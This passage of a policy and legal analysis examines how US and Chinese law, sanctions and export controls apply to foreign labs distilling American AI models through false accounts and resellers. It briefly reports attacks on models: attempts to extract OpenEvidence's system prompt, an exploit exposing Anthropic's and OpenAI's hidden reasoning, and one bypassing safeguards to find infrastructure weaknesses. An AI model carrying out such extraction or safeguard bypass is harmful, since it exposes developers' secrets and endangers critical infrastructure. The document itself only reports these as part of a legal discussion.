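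Federal copyright law can also defeat an American developer's contract claim, because it overrides state-law claims that amount to copyright under another name. Courts disagree about when that happens. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a federal appeals court enforced a licence that barred commercial use of a telephone directory on CD-ROM, although the listings had no copyright. In 2024, a federal judge in California dismissed X's contract claims against Bright Data, a firm that scraped its site, because X was trying to control posts whose copyright belonged to its users. A model's answers are more like the telephone listings than X's posts, which should help the developer, but the outcome would depend on the court. Guan's *Towards a Balanced Legal Framework of AI Distillation* lists the copyright override among the obstacles to contract claims.

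Damages may also be hard to win. A copier that paid for subscriptions has paid for at least part of what it took, and a court may hesitate to award damages for sales the developer might have lost to a better Chinese model. Collecting damages from a company in Beijing would be harder still.

### Copyright

Copyright hardly helps the developer because American law requires a human author. In March 2025 the federal appeals court in Washington confirmed this in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, a case about an image whose only listed author was a machine. Two months earlier, the US Copyright Office had concluded that prompts alone generally don't involve enough human contribution for protection. According to Fenwick's *DeepSeek, Model Distillation, and the Future of AI IP Protection*, the Office also rejected arguments that the law should change to counter foreign distillation of American models.

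Chinese courts have been somewhat more willing to grant copyright to people who make things with AI, but the Beijing Internet Court requires them to prove their creative effort, according to The National Law Review. In either country the copyright would belong to the person who wrote the prompts, and OpenAI's terms assign whatever rights exist in an answer to the customer. If a distiller holds any copyright, it is probably in the answers it collected.

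Copyright covers the code that runs a model, but a distiller never sees that code. Philipp (2026), in *From Prompt to Clone*, finds infringement unlikely under existing law. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, agrees, and warns that treating a model's answers as its developer's property would give the developer control over later uses of text it didn't write.

### Trade secrets

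Distillers can defend against a trade-secret claim by arguing that an answer sent to anyone with an account isn't secret. They can also point out that the law allows reverse engineering, which means buying a product and working out how it functions. The American statute expressly allows it. In Europe, recital 16 of the directive allows it for lawfully acquired products unless a contract restricts it, as *You wouldn't steal a car or clone Claude* notes.

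False accounts weaken the second defence. The American statute counts "misrepresentation" as an improper way to get a secret, and a company that lied to open an account can't easily claim that it acquired the product lawfully. TRIPS also treats breach of contract as a dishonest commercial practice. But the developer must still identify a secret that the copier got.

One theory, set out on Mondaq, is that the trade secret is everything the model has learned, which the owner spent billions of dollars to produce and made available only through controlled access. The nearest precedent is *Compulife v. Newman*, in which an American appeals court let a trade-secret claim proceed over the mass scraping of life-insurance quotes that anyone could look up one at a time. On this reasoning, a person who takes enough public answers may end up with the private database behind them. Sokhansanj thinks the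 case doesn't extend to distillation, because it concerned a proprietary database and allegations of copied code. Also, an insurance database is a finite list that a scraper can reconstruct, but no number of answers will reproduce a model's weights.

Hidden reasoning is a better candidate for trade-secret protection than ordinary answers. Sokhansanj wrote in July 2026 that the legal position would be different if distillers could get full non-public reasoning chains, but that there was no evidence they could. That conclusion is now in doubt because the exploit found in August exposed the reasoning of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. The developers hid this reasoning deliberately, it has commercial value because rivals lack it, and ordinary customers don't receive it. A developer that could prove a specific company used the exploit and trained on the results would have a much stronger trade-secret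 claim than one with only a log of ordinary answers.

In the closest thing to a test case, OpenEvidence, a medical search company, sued over attempts to extract its system prompt, the hidden instructions that guide its AI assistant. The defendants argued that the prompt couldn't be secret because they had merely asked the assistant for it. OpenEvidence then dropped its trade-secret and copyright claims, so the court never decided whether tricking a model is an "improper means" of getting a trade secret, according to Steptoe. Bloomberg Law reports that in the company's suit against its rival Doximity, a federal judge in Massachusetts has let the claims of computer fraud, breach of contract and unjust enrichment go ahead. Sarah Tishler, a trade-secret litigator, told the New York Times that it isn't clear whether distillation is illegal, as quoted in Beck Reed Riden's *The New York Times Features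 Sarah Tishler's Analysis of Legal Gray Areas*.

### False accounts

Among American laws, computer-fraud law best fits the conduct that the companies and agencies describe, but it punishes only how copiers gain access to a model and does not cover training another model on its answers.

Breaking a website's rules isn't enough to violate the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer who took money to search a licence-plate database hadn't violated the act, because he was entitled to use the database and his improper motive didn't change that. A year earlier, a federal judge in Washington had held that researchers who planned to open fictitious accounts on hiring websites wouldn't commit a crime merely by breaching the sites' terms. A distiller who used one account in a false name might well escape liability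 on the same reasoning.

The legal position changes once the provider blocks the distiller. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) recounts that in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016) the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that a platform may revoke an outside company's access even when users have agreed to let it in. Anthropic says that it banned accounts and that new ones replaced them within hours. Sokhansanj also cites *United States v. Cuomo*, in which another appeals court upheld the CFAA convictions of defendants who had entered other people's credentials on a public state website to extract protected records.

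A ruling of 4 August 2026 makes it less clear whom to sue. Amazon had accused Perplexity of unlawful access because Perplexity's AI agent shopped on Amazon for customers. The Ninth Circuit lifted an injunction against Perplexity, holding that the customer, not Perplexity, had probably "accessed" Amazon's computers. The agent took screenshots on the customer's machine and sent them to Perplexity, whose servers never contacted Amazon's directly. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) stresses that the court left contract claims open and that direct contact between servers might have changed the result.

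A reseller that runs thousands of Claude accounts normally does have that direct contact, so the ruling offers it little protection. It is less clear how the ruling applies to the laboratory behind the reseller. The laboratory's employees may never connect to Anthropic's computers, but they choose the prompts, and the judges focused on the person who directs the tool. However, a court might not treat a reseller as a tool, because it is a business with its own staff.

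A company suing under the CFAA must also show a loss of at least $5,000 within a year. Some courts count only technological harm, such as damaged files or the cost of investigating a break-in. *Tenth Circuit Broadens CFAA 'Loss' Beyond Technological Harm* explains that the Tenth Circuit took a wider view in *Moxie v. Nielsen*, where a pest-control company allegedly bribed its rival's representatives to hand over password-protected sales data. A developer that spent months tracing fake accounts should meet either test.

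Wire fraud, the American crime of using electronic communications in a scheme to get money or property by lying, carries up to 20 years in prison. In *Kousisis v. United States* (May 2025), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors needn't prove that the defendant meant to cause a financial loss, so a distiller who paid full price could still be guilty. But the model's answers would have to count as property. The same court ruled in 2023 that depriving someone of information needed for an economic decision isn't property fraud, so hiding a customer's identity from Anthropic wouldn't be enough.

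All these charges share a practical weakness, because American prosecutors can rarely arrest a researcher who stays in China.

### China's own law

China's competition law may fit the copying campaigns better than any American statute. According to Greenberg Traurig's *China's Anti-Unfair Competition Law* (2025), Article 13 of the revised law, in force since 15 October 2025, bars a business from using fraud or evading technical controls to get or use data that another business legitimately holds, if this damages the other's interests. The National Law Review applies the rule to data collected for AI training, for instance by crawlers that bypass a site's protections. Quarles notes that Article 40 extends the law to some conduct abroad.

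Article 13 doesn't require the data to be secret or a human to have written it, which removes the main obstacles in American trade-secret and copyright law. A developer would still have to persuade a Chinese court that an answer produced for a customer remains the developer's data. Anthropic would also have to explain how the copying hurt it in a market where it refuses to sell. No American developer is known to have brought such a case, and a developer might not expect a fair hearing. But Article 13 weakens the Chinese commerce ministry's claim that the American complaints have no legal basis.

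### What states owe each other

International law mostly binds states, and nobody has shown that Beijing directed the known copying campaigns. Even if a state's own hackers took a weights file, it isn't clear that they would break international law. No general rule forbids espionage in peacetime, whether for military plans or commercial secrets. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a 2017 study by legal experts of how existing law applies to cyber operations, concluded that cyber espionage by a state is not unlawful in itself, although the method might be. The 2015 pledge between the United States and China against commercial hacking would have added little if the law had already forbidden it.

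TRIPS doesn't fill the gap. Article 39 requires China to give foreign companies a way to protect their secrets under Chinese law, but it is usually read as not regulating what one member's intelligence services do on another's territory.

Some governments and scholars argue that hacking into a computer in another country violates that country's sovereignty. France said in 2019 that a state's unauthorised penetration of French systems could breach French sovereignty. Britain has held since 2018 that sovereignty is a principle and that current law has no separate rule against such operations. On the British view, an operation is unlawful only if it breaks another rule, such as the ban on intervening in another state's affairs, and that ban requires coercion, which quiet copying lacks. Even the French view fits distillation poorly, because the requests go to an interface that the developer built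 to receive them.

The other argument rests on a state's duty to prevent harm from its territory. Besides the Corfu Channel judgment, its supporters cite the Trail Smelter arbitration, which ended in 1941 and held Canada responsible for fumes from a smelter in British Columbia that damaged land in Washington State. The tribunal limited the duty to serious harm proven by clear and convincing evidence. That harm was physical, and extending the duty to lost revenue or a shrinking technical lead would be a long step. The United States is also badly placed to make the argument, because in 2021 it told a UN expert group on cyberspace that it had not found enough state practice to support a general duty of this kind.

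### The double-standard objection

In July 2026, after the White House accused Moonshot of distilling Fable, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned of possible sanctions and wrote that "open source is not open season on American IP", The Indian Express reports. Moonshot said that Kimi K3's gains came from changes to its architecture. China's commerce ministry (MOFCOM) replied on 27 July that the charges had no factual or legal basis and amounted to "AI hegemonism". It added that, as it understood, many American companies had distilled Chinese models, and that nearly 200 American start-ups had asked Washington not to cut off Chinese open-source models. It promised "all necessary measures" against any action that caused China substantive harm.

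CSET, the Georgetown centre that Toner heads, points out in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States* that the ministry denied the distillation while calling the practice widespread. Both claims can be true, but the second makes the first harder to believe. In a second statement on 9 September, the ministry focused more on defending the technique, calling it a neutral method that developers everywhere use. It also accused American companies of abusing their position by writing broad geographic restrictions into their user agreements, according to Sinocism's *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026).

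The ministry is right that American companies distil Chinese models. Nvidia, for example, has published training data made from DeepSeek R1's answers. Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) gives a weaker example, Cursor, because building on Moonshot's open weights isn't distillation. Its stronger examples of distillation are Alpaca and Vicuna, early chatbots that researchers at Stanford and Berkeley trained on the output of OpenAI's models. Elon Musk has since testified that xAI distilled OpenAI's models to some extent and that AI companies generally do this to one another.

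The broader complaint is about what American models were trained on. In June 2025 a federal judge in California ruled that Anthropic's training on lawfully acquired books was fair use, an exception to copyright, but let claims over roughly seven million pirated books proceed. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, and Fortune (2026) recalled the settlement the day after Anthropic published its February accusations. In August 2026 units of Sony Music and Warner Music sued Anthropic over what they called one of history's largest thefts of intellectual property, according to *Sony, Warner sue Anthropic, alleging "blatant theft" of intellectual property* (Axios, 2026).

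American developers defend their training by arguing that a model that learns from a text doesn't steal it, and that an author can't forbid the learning. A distiller can make the same argument with more justification, because the authors held copyright in their books and nobody holds copyright in most of Claude's answers. The distiller has usually paid something, too. This is a serious legal objection as well as a charge of hypocrisy. If novelists can't stop a model from learning from their novels, it is hard to see why Anthropic should have a stronger right over its model's answers.

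One possible distinction is that a distiller builds a direct substitute for the model it learned from. In February 2025 a federal judge in Delaware rejected a fair-use defence from Ross Intelligence, which had used summaries from the legal database Westlaw to train a competing research tool. The case then went to appeal. The Westlaw summaries were protected by copyright, however, so this reasoning doesn't give a developer any right over answers that aren't.

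Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* replies that the accused companies used tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts to get round deliberate restrictions. That answers the ministry's comparison with American firms that distil Chinese models, at least where the Chinese developer gave permission. DeepSeek, for example, released R1 under a licence that expressly allows distillation, and nobody needs a false account to use a model on their own computer. The fraud does much less to distinguish the campaigns from American companies' use of pirated books or their scraping of websites that prohibited it. The argument also doesn't apply to the training itself, since a company that distilled Claude through an honest account would have committed at most a breach of contract. Geographic bans wouldn't justify false accounts even if they left Chinese firms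 no honest way to get access, because a seller is generally free to refuse a customer.

Just Security adds that authors can hold American developers to account in American courts, and the $1.5 billion settlement supports this. No Chinese laboratory has paid anything comparable, although no American developer seems to have tried suing one in China.

The security argument doesn't depend on American companies having behaved well, including in Anthropic's use of other people's books. Just Security cites research that found dozens of Chinese military procurement contracts for systems built on DeepSeek models. If abilities taken from Claude or ChatGPT reach the Chinese armed forces through such contracts, Washington has a reason to act. But it would have the same reason to act against an equally capable Chinese model that had learned nothing from an American one, so the argument can't show that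 distillation is theft. It is also unlikely to persuade governments such as Brazil's or Indonesia's if they don't regard the Chinese army as a threat, though they might well agree that companies shouldn't open accounts under false names.

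## What can one government do alone, and does it reach an online service?

A lawsuit against a laboratory in Beijing would be slow and hard to enforce, but the US government can punish a foreign company without going to court. The Commerce Department can cut the company off from American goods, and the Treasury can cut it off from American business altogether. By early December 2026, neither department was known to have used these powers against anyone for distillation. One reason is that the US government has not wanted to upset the Chinese government. Another is that the power it uses most readily covers shipped items, and a company that distils Claude receives only text.

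### The Entity List

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, keeps the Entity List. To add a company, officials need only "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that it is involved in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved. According to Just Security, the public record on distillation appears to meet this standard.

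A supplier needs a licence to send a listed company any item covered by the US export regulations, even an ordinary one, and BIS usually presumes it will refuse. The rule binds suppliers in every country because the regulations follow American products wherever they go. The regulations also cover some goods that foreign factories make with American technology, and how many they cover depends partly on the wording of the company's entry on the list. When BIS listed the data-centre company Megaspeed in November 2026, it left out Footnote 4, a note that brings in more of these goods. A former White House official argued that without the note, the listing would hardly affect Megaspeed's supply of Nvidia chips, which mostly come from factories in Taiwan. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* disagrees, because a separate rule already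 covers the most advanced chips worldwide.

A BIS listing doesn't freeze a company's money, and Americans can still buy from the company, use its models and sell it AI-generated answers. BIS listed Zhipu, also known as Z.AI, in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's armed forces through AI. The 3.4 million exchanges with Claude that Anthropic later attributed to Zhipu broke Anthropic's terms, but on the Commerce Department's usual reading of its rules, the listing didn't bar Anthropic from providing the answers.

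### Blocking sanctions

To use IEEPA, the president must declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or largely from abroad. An executive order then sets out what conduct can lead to sanctions, and the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) names the people and companies to be sanctioned. Americans may not provide services to a named company. An answer from an online model is a service even if it isn't an export, so blocking a company would directly cover its API access.

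These sanctions bind American citizens and residents wherever they are, companies organised under US law, and anyone in the United States. A cloud company in Singapore can mostly ignore them, unless it involves an American firm in the deal or the order lets the Treasury sanction foreigners who give a blocked company material support. OFAC can also impose civil penalties on an American company that didn't know it was dealing with a blocked party. If the Treasury blocked Moonshot AI, Anthropic would therefore have a strong reason to find out who was behind each reseller.

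Under its 50 percent rule, OFAC adds together the stakes of blocked owners, so a firm owned 30 percent by one blocked company and 25 percent by another is also blocked, even if OFAC never named it. BIS adopted a similar rule for the Entity List in September 2025 but suspended it that November as part of a trade truce with China. The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026 (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025), but BIS has since extended it, according to a notice listed in PolicyRisk's *Three Chinese Chipmakers Lose Their Special U.S. Export Privileges*. For now, a listed laboratory's subsidiary can buy what its parent can't, unless BIS lists the subsidiary as well.

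### Two sanctions powers aimed at theft

The Treasury could sanction a distiller without a new national emergency if the conduct fell under Executive Order 13694, which President Obama signed in 2015 to deal with malicious hacking from abroad. The order allows the Treasury to block the property of those responsible for cyber-enabled activity that poses a significant threat to the country's security, foreign policy or economy and causes, among other harms, a significant misappropriation of trade secrets or economic resources for commercial advantage. It also covers foreign companies that knowingly profit from trade secrets stolen this way.

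A laboratory that hired hackers to copy a weights file would fit this order well. Distillation through false accounts fits less certainly, because the Treasury would have to argue that the model's answers were economic resources and that buying them under a false name misappropriated them. Just Security suggests the order might cover distillation, but prefers a new order that names AI and allows penalties short of full blocking.

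The Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 applies to foreigners who knowingly engaged in, or benefited from, significant theft of American trade secrets, if the theft is likely to contribute to a significant threat to national security or the economy. Once the president identifies a company that meets this test, the president must impose at least five of twelve sanctions, one of which is full blocking. According to *AI Distillation Attacks*, a memo from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, the act also covers anyone who gave the theft significant support. That wording is broad enough to cover the resellers.

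The government first used the act on 24 February 2026, more than three years after it became law, against a Russian broker of hacking tools and its associates. That case involved software stolen from an American contractor, and nobody disputes that the software contained trade secrets. IAPS concedes that treating a model's answers as trade secrets would be "a novel interpretation". The hidden reasoning exposed by the exploit found in August 2026 would support a stronger trade-secret claim. The act's mandatory penalties may also discourage its use, since a president who wants room to bargain with Beijing has a reason not to make the finding that triggers them.

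### The White House memorandum

NSTM-4, the White House memorandum of April 2026, instructs federal agencies and does not prohibit companies from doing anything. In it, the administration promises to share information about distillation with American developers, help them coordinate, develop good defensive practices and "explore a range of measures" to hold the copiers accountable. The State Department also sent Beijing a formal complaint, and the Chinese embassy called the accusations "pure slander".

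Uren found the promises reasonable but weak, and compared them to the measures that had failed to stop two decades of Chinese intellectual-property theft. Uren also noted that the memorandum left out chip controls, and suggested that President Trump's coming meeting with Xi Jinping might explain the omission.

| Instrument | Whom it binds | Would it stop an American company from answering a named laboratory's requests? |
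|---|---|---|
| Entity List | Suppliers of controlled items in any country | No |
| New blocking order under IEEPA | Americans, and foreign supporters if the order covers them | Yes |
| Executive Order 13694 | The same | Yes, if the Treasury names the laboratory |
| Protecting American Intellectual Property Act | The same, where the president chooses blocking | Only if blocking is among the sanctions chosen |
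| NSTM-4 | Federal agencies | No |

### Why an answer is not an export

The export regulations cover commodities, software and technology. BIS once advised that selling computing capacity falls outside them, because the provider sends the customer none of the three. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes this advice as widely cited. A customer who rents a server uses a machine that stays where it is, just as a customer who prompts Claude uses a model that stays on somebody else's computers.

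Zhipu is on the US Entity List, so sending it an ordinary American laptop or Claude's weights without a licence would break US export rules. But answering three million of its prompts would not break them unless an answer contained controlled technology, such as details of how to make an advanced chip.

BIS once had AI model weights on its control list. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries by how freely they could buy advanced chips and created an entry, 4E091, for model weights. According to Faegre Drinker (2025), the entry covered only closed-weight models trained with more than $10^{26}$ computational operations, and a companion rule extended American control to some weights produced abroad.

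The weights control never took practical effect. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but two days earlier the Commerce Department announced in a press release that it would rescind the rule, as Pillsbury recounts. The official in charge of BIS told enforcement staff not to apply it, according to Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. The weights control stayed on the books until 19 November 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), although people often describe it as rescinded in May 2025.

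Even if BIS had enforced it, the control would have done little about either kind of copying. Hackers who steal weights don't apply for licences, and 4E091 didn't cover distillation because distillers use a model's outputs without ever receiving its weights. The control would mainly have governed where American companies could install their own models and whom they could license them to.

### The November 2026 rule on renting chips

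On the same day that it removed 4E091, BIS partly abandoned its old advice on cloud computing. Chinese companies that couldn't buy advanced chips had been renting them in other countries, and National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose to become top importers of the chips. The new rule is meant to ensure that companies can't get round existing controls through data centres in third countries, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). ("Super intelligence" is the current administration's term for AI.)

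A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any foreign data centre that it knows provides more than a set amount of computing to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. BIS measures the amount in total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. An Nvidia H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. The limit is 12 million, and

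$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000}{15{,}800} \approx 760.$$

About 760 chips is a small number for an AI data centre. WilmerHale notes that the AI Diffusion Rule had let companies export more than twice that amount as a low-volume order, without a licence.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a data centre, like the exporter, needs a licence if it starts serving Chinese customers after it has installed the chips. It adds that a data centre that was already serving them above the limit has 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to get one. If a foreign data centre can't or won't show who its customers are, BIS will presume that the supplier knew of a violation.

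Part of the rule comes close to covering online models. In the rule's preamble, BIS extends the licence requirement to a data centre whose customer isn't Chinese but supplies AI models to a Chinese company. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) gives the same interpretation. If an American developer rented chips in Frankfurt and served its model from there to a laboratory in Hangzhou, the chip supplier would apparently need a licence, provided the computing passed the limit and the supplier knew about it. If the developer moved the same work to Virginia, the rule wouldn't apply because no chip would have left the United States. American developers run much of their service from American data centres, so most distillation would remain outside the rule.

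BIS's legal power to issue all of this is also doubtful. WilmerHale points out that the bureau had lobbied Congress for a law giving it authority over remote access, which suggests it thought it needed one. BIS also now maintains that an October 2023 rule already banned some of these arrangements, and it invites companies to report their own past violations. Morrison Foerster calls the bureau's assertions about past deployments "significant but contestable".

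### Two bills that would change the law

The Remote Access Security Act, the law BIS wanted, would give the Commerce Department clear authority over foreign access to controlled technology through cloud services. The House of Representatives passed it in January 2026, but the Senate had not done so by 17 November, according to ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*. The bill would give the November rule a clearer legal basis, but it wouldn't by itself bring distillation under export control. A distiller uses a model, and since the removal of 4E091 no entry on the control list describes a closed model's weights. The department would probably have to write a new entry and then treat prompting the model as remote access to it.

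H.R. 8283 would penalise the improper querying itself, so it avoids the question of what counts as an export. The penalties could include blocking, which covers services. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in April 2026, and the only known formal step since then is its sponsor's amendment in June.

Both bills lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, unless they become law before then, on their own or as part of another bill. The annual defence act is the obvious bill to add them to, because congressional leaders have already agreed to attach three bills on chips and chipmaking equipment to it.

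A third proposal, the Cloud Security Act, which two House members introduced in June 2026, would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). The bill could also help with distillation. CNAS notes that cloud companies see the traffic to the models they host but promise customers not to share it with the models' developers.

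### June 2026: the government switches off two models

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls on online models, though not to stop distillation. It ordered Anthropic to get licences before providing its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to any foreign person. Baker McKenzie reports that the department had been told of an exploit that could bypass the models' safeguards and make them find weaknesses in critical infrastructure. Anthropic disputed the concern and disagreed with the order.

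The order applied to foreigners in the United States as well as abroad. According to *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), Anthropic couldn't quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it turned both models off for everyone. An AI company usually knows a customer's email address, payment card and internet address, but none of these shows citizenship. Engineers from a dozen countries might also share one American firm's account. Serving even one foreign user without a licence would have broken the order, so switching off the models was the only safe way to comply at short notice.

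Businesses and government users in allied countries lost access to the models without warning. The department allowed release to specific trusted partners later in June, according to the title of a Mayer Brown note that Woodward and Rogoyski cite. Access returned on 1 July, according to an October 2026 Lawfare analysis, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*.

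The department's legal basis for demanding an export licence is unclear, because its own advice puts the service outside the export rules. Baker McKenzie's lawyer, who had not seen the order, expected it to rest at least partly on the export regulations. These treat showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's country, which would explain why the order covered foreigners living in America. BIS can also tell an individual company that it needs a licence for a particular item or customer. Neither power makes it clear whether answering a prompt counts as transferring technology, and no court is known to have ruled on the order before the models came back.

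The episode shows that Washington can control access to an American online service within hours, despite doubts about the law. It gave the order to the provider, whose offices and staff are in the United States. The Commerce Department could use the same method much more narrowly, by telling Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that they need a licence to serve six named Chinese companies or anyone acting for them. But the developers already refuse to serve those companies and have trouble recognising them, and a letter from the department wouldn't make recognising them any easier.

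The shutdown is also relevant to the dispute over Kimi K3, which Moonshot released on 16 July. Fable 5 was unavailable for nearly three of the five weeks before the release, so Moonshot would have had less time to train K3 on Fable 5's answers.

### What the courts may not allow

In 1988 Congress barred presidents from using IEEPA to regulate, even indirectly, the import or export of information and informational materials such as books and films. In 1994 it specified that this exemption applies "regardless of format or medium of transmission". Courts relied on the exemption to block President Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok. In August 2020 Trump used IEEPA against the app's Chinese owner, ByteDance, and the Commerce Department then prohibited app stores from offering TikTok and American companies from hosting it. Judge Carl Nichols in Washington blocked the app-store ban that September.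 In October Judge Wendy Beetlestone in Pennsylvania blocked the wider restrictions, ruling for three TikTok creators who had sued. Both judges found that the government was probably regulating informational materials indirectly, because TikTok's users exchange films, photographs and news. Nichols blocked the remaining restrictions in December, and President Biden revoked the order in 2021.

A laboratory cut off from Claude might argue that the exemption for information also covers a model's answers. The Treasury would have a good reply, because its regulations for several sanctions programmes limit the exemption to material that is complete when the transaction takes place. A finished film meets that condition, but an answer that a model writes on request does not. A court might read the statute more broadly than the Treasury, and nobody has tested the point on an AI service.

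The exemption would be a more serious obstacle to an order barring Americans from downloading a Chinese open-weight model, because the model file is already complete and published worldwide. Congress could still ban such downloads, since the exemption limits only what presidents may do under IEEPA. Congress legislated against TikTok in 2024, and the Supreme Court upheld that law against a free-speech challenge in January 2025.

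A cryptocurrency case raises a second problem, which concerns open-weight models. In 2022 the Treasury blocked Tornado Cash, a service that pools users' cryptocurrency so that outsiders can't trace it, after North Korean hackers had used it to launder stolen money. Part of the service was a set of programs on a public blockchain that nobody could change or remove. In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (November 2024), the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, held that the Treasury couldn't block these programs. IEEPA lets the government block foreigners' property, and the judges reasoned that nobody can own something that nobody can control or keep others from using. The Treasury lifted the sanctions on Tornado Cash in March 2025.

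Moonshot likewise can't recall copies of its models that people have already downloaded. If the Treasury blocked the company, American firms would have to stop paying it and stop using its API, but they could cite *Van Loon* to argue that they may keep running the weights on their own machines. The comparison isn't exact, because Moonshot may keep rights under the licence it publishes with a model, and those rights could count as property. An American company that owed Moonshot a licence fee would be in a much weaker position than one that owed it nothing.

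Companies find it harder to challenge the Entity List in court, because the export-control statute exempts most BIS decisions from the law under which courts ordinarily review agency actions. The Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies (the Section 1260H list) has no such exemption. Alibaba sued over its inclusion in June 2026, and in late October a federal judge ruled in its favour and blocked some of the restrictions, according to *Alibaba rejects US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary* in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, which cited Reuters.

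### A proposal to escalate in three phases

The most detailed plan for using these powers together is Khawam and Schnabel's, published in Just Security in 2026. They want Washington to raise the pressure gradually and state at each step what a laboratory could do to end it, such as dismantling its network of false accounts and making a verifiable commitment to stop distilling. Blocking China's leading AI companies at once would invite retaliation and leave Washington with nothing further to threaten.

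In phase 1, BIS would add DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax to the Entity List, with an exception for talks on AI safety. The listing would override the looser policy on chip sales to China that the administration adopted in January 2026.

In phase 2, the president would declare an emergency over the misappropriation of American AI and issue a new order under IEEPA. American cloud companies could no longer provide the listed laboratories with computing for training. The Treasury would block executives, researchers and engineers who took part in documented campaigns, along with the operators of the reseller networks. The government would also add the laboratories to the Pentagon's 1260H list and to a Treasury list that restricts American investment in companies tied to the Chinese military or surveillance industry.

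In phase 3, if the laboratories had not changed their conduct, the Treasury would block them entirely. It would also threaten sanctions against foreign cloud companies that served them and against people who diverted American chips to them.

The plan leaves the central gap open until phase 3, because the listing in phase 1 doesn't cover API answers and the cloud ban in phase 2 covers computing for training, not the use of another company's model. Until then, it would be illegal to sell Claude's answers to a sanctioned reseller or researcher but legal to sell them to the laboratory itself. CNAS's proposed order against providing AI services to named companies would close that gap earlier, without freezing anyone's assets. The plan's first penalties may still deter a laboratory by denying it chips, which matter more to it than Claude's answers do.

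Later events have affected several of the plan's assumptions. The November rule on renting chips already does part of what phase 2 would do, and it applies to every Chinese company rather than three. Alibaba's court victory makes a military listing look less secure. The extended truce on subsidiaries weakens phase 1, as Khawam and Schnabel feared it might.

Phase 1 nearly happened. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported on 17 June that a panel of officials from several departments had approved adding DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List. The administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing.

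BIS is not known to have added any Chinese AI company to the list for distillation since then. On 23 November 2026 it did list Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba, along with Megaspeed and five other companies in Southeast Asia. It cited a significant risk that they would divert advanced chips to unauthorised users, but gave no details of any violation by Apex. Alibaba denies that Apex ever diverted restricted chips. BIS did not mention the 151 million exchanges with Claude that Anthropic had attributed to Alibaba two months earlier.

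## How does a blocked customer still reach the service?

Alibaba's presence in Singapore also gave it lawful access to American AI models. In July 2026 OpenAI and Google confirmed to the Financial Times that they had supplied AI services to Singapore-registered subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Google are selling AI to blacklisted Chinese firms*). The Pentagon lists all three parent companies as Chinese military companies, but the list mainly restricts the Pentagon's own purchases, so the sales were legal.

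A blocked customer can reach the service through a company, account or server in a country where the restriction doesn't apply, which is called jurisdictional routing. Chinese customers can also go through cloud platforms, routing services and grey-market resellers. A laboratory that only wants training data can skip the service and buy records of other people's conversations with a model.

### Subsidiaries in permitted countries

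A subsidiary is a separate legal person, so Alibaba's Singapore unit is subject to Singapore law, signs contracts in its own name and pays its own bills. Singapore's government told parliament in 2025 that it had no legal obligation to enforce other countries' unilateral export controls. The country has long presented itself as a place all sides can trust, according to *Both U.S. and Chinese AI firms are setting up shop in Singapore* (Ang, 2026). OpenAI and Google DeepMind both opened applied AI laboratories there in the year to June 2026, while Tencent expanded its investment.

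A subsidiary that buys under its own name hides very little, since the provider can look up its parent company. According to OODA Loop's *OpenAI and Google sell AI models to blacklisted China groups*, OpenAI told the Financial Times that in June 2026 it suspended API access for users affiliated with Alibaba after detecting possible distillation. It could hardly have singled out those users without knowing who they worked for.

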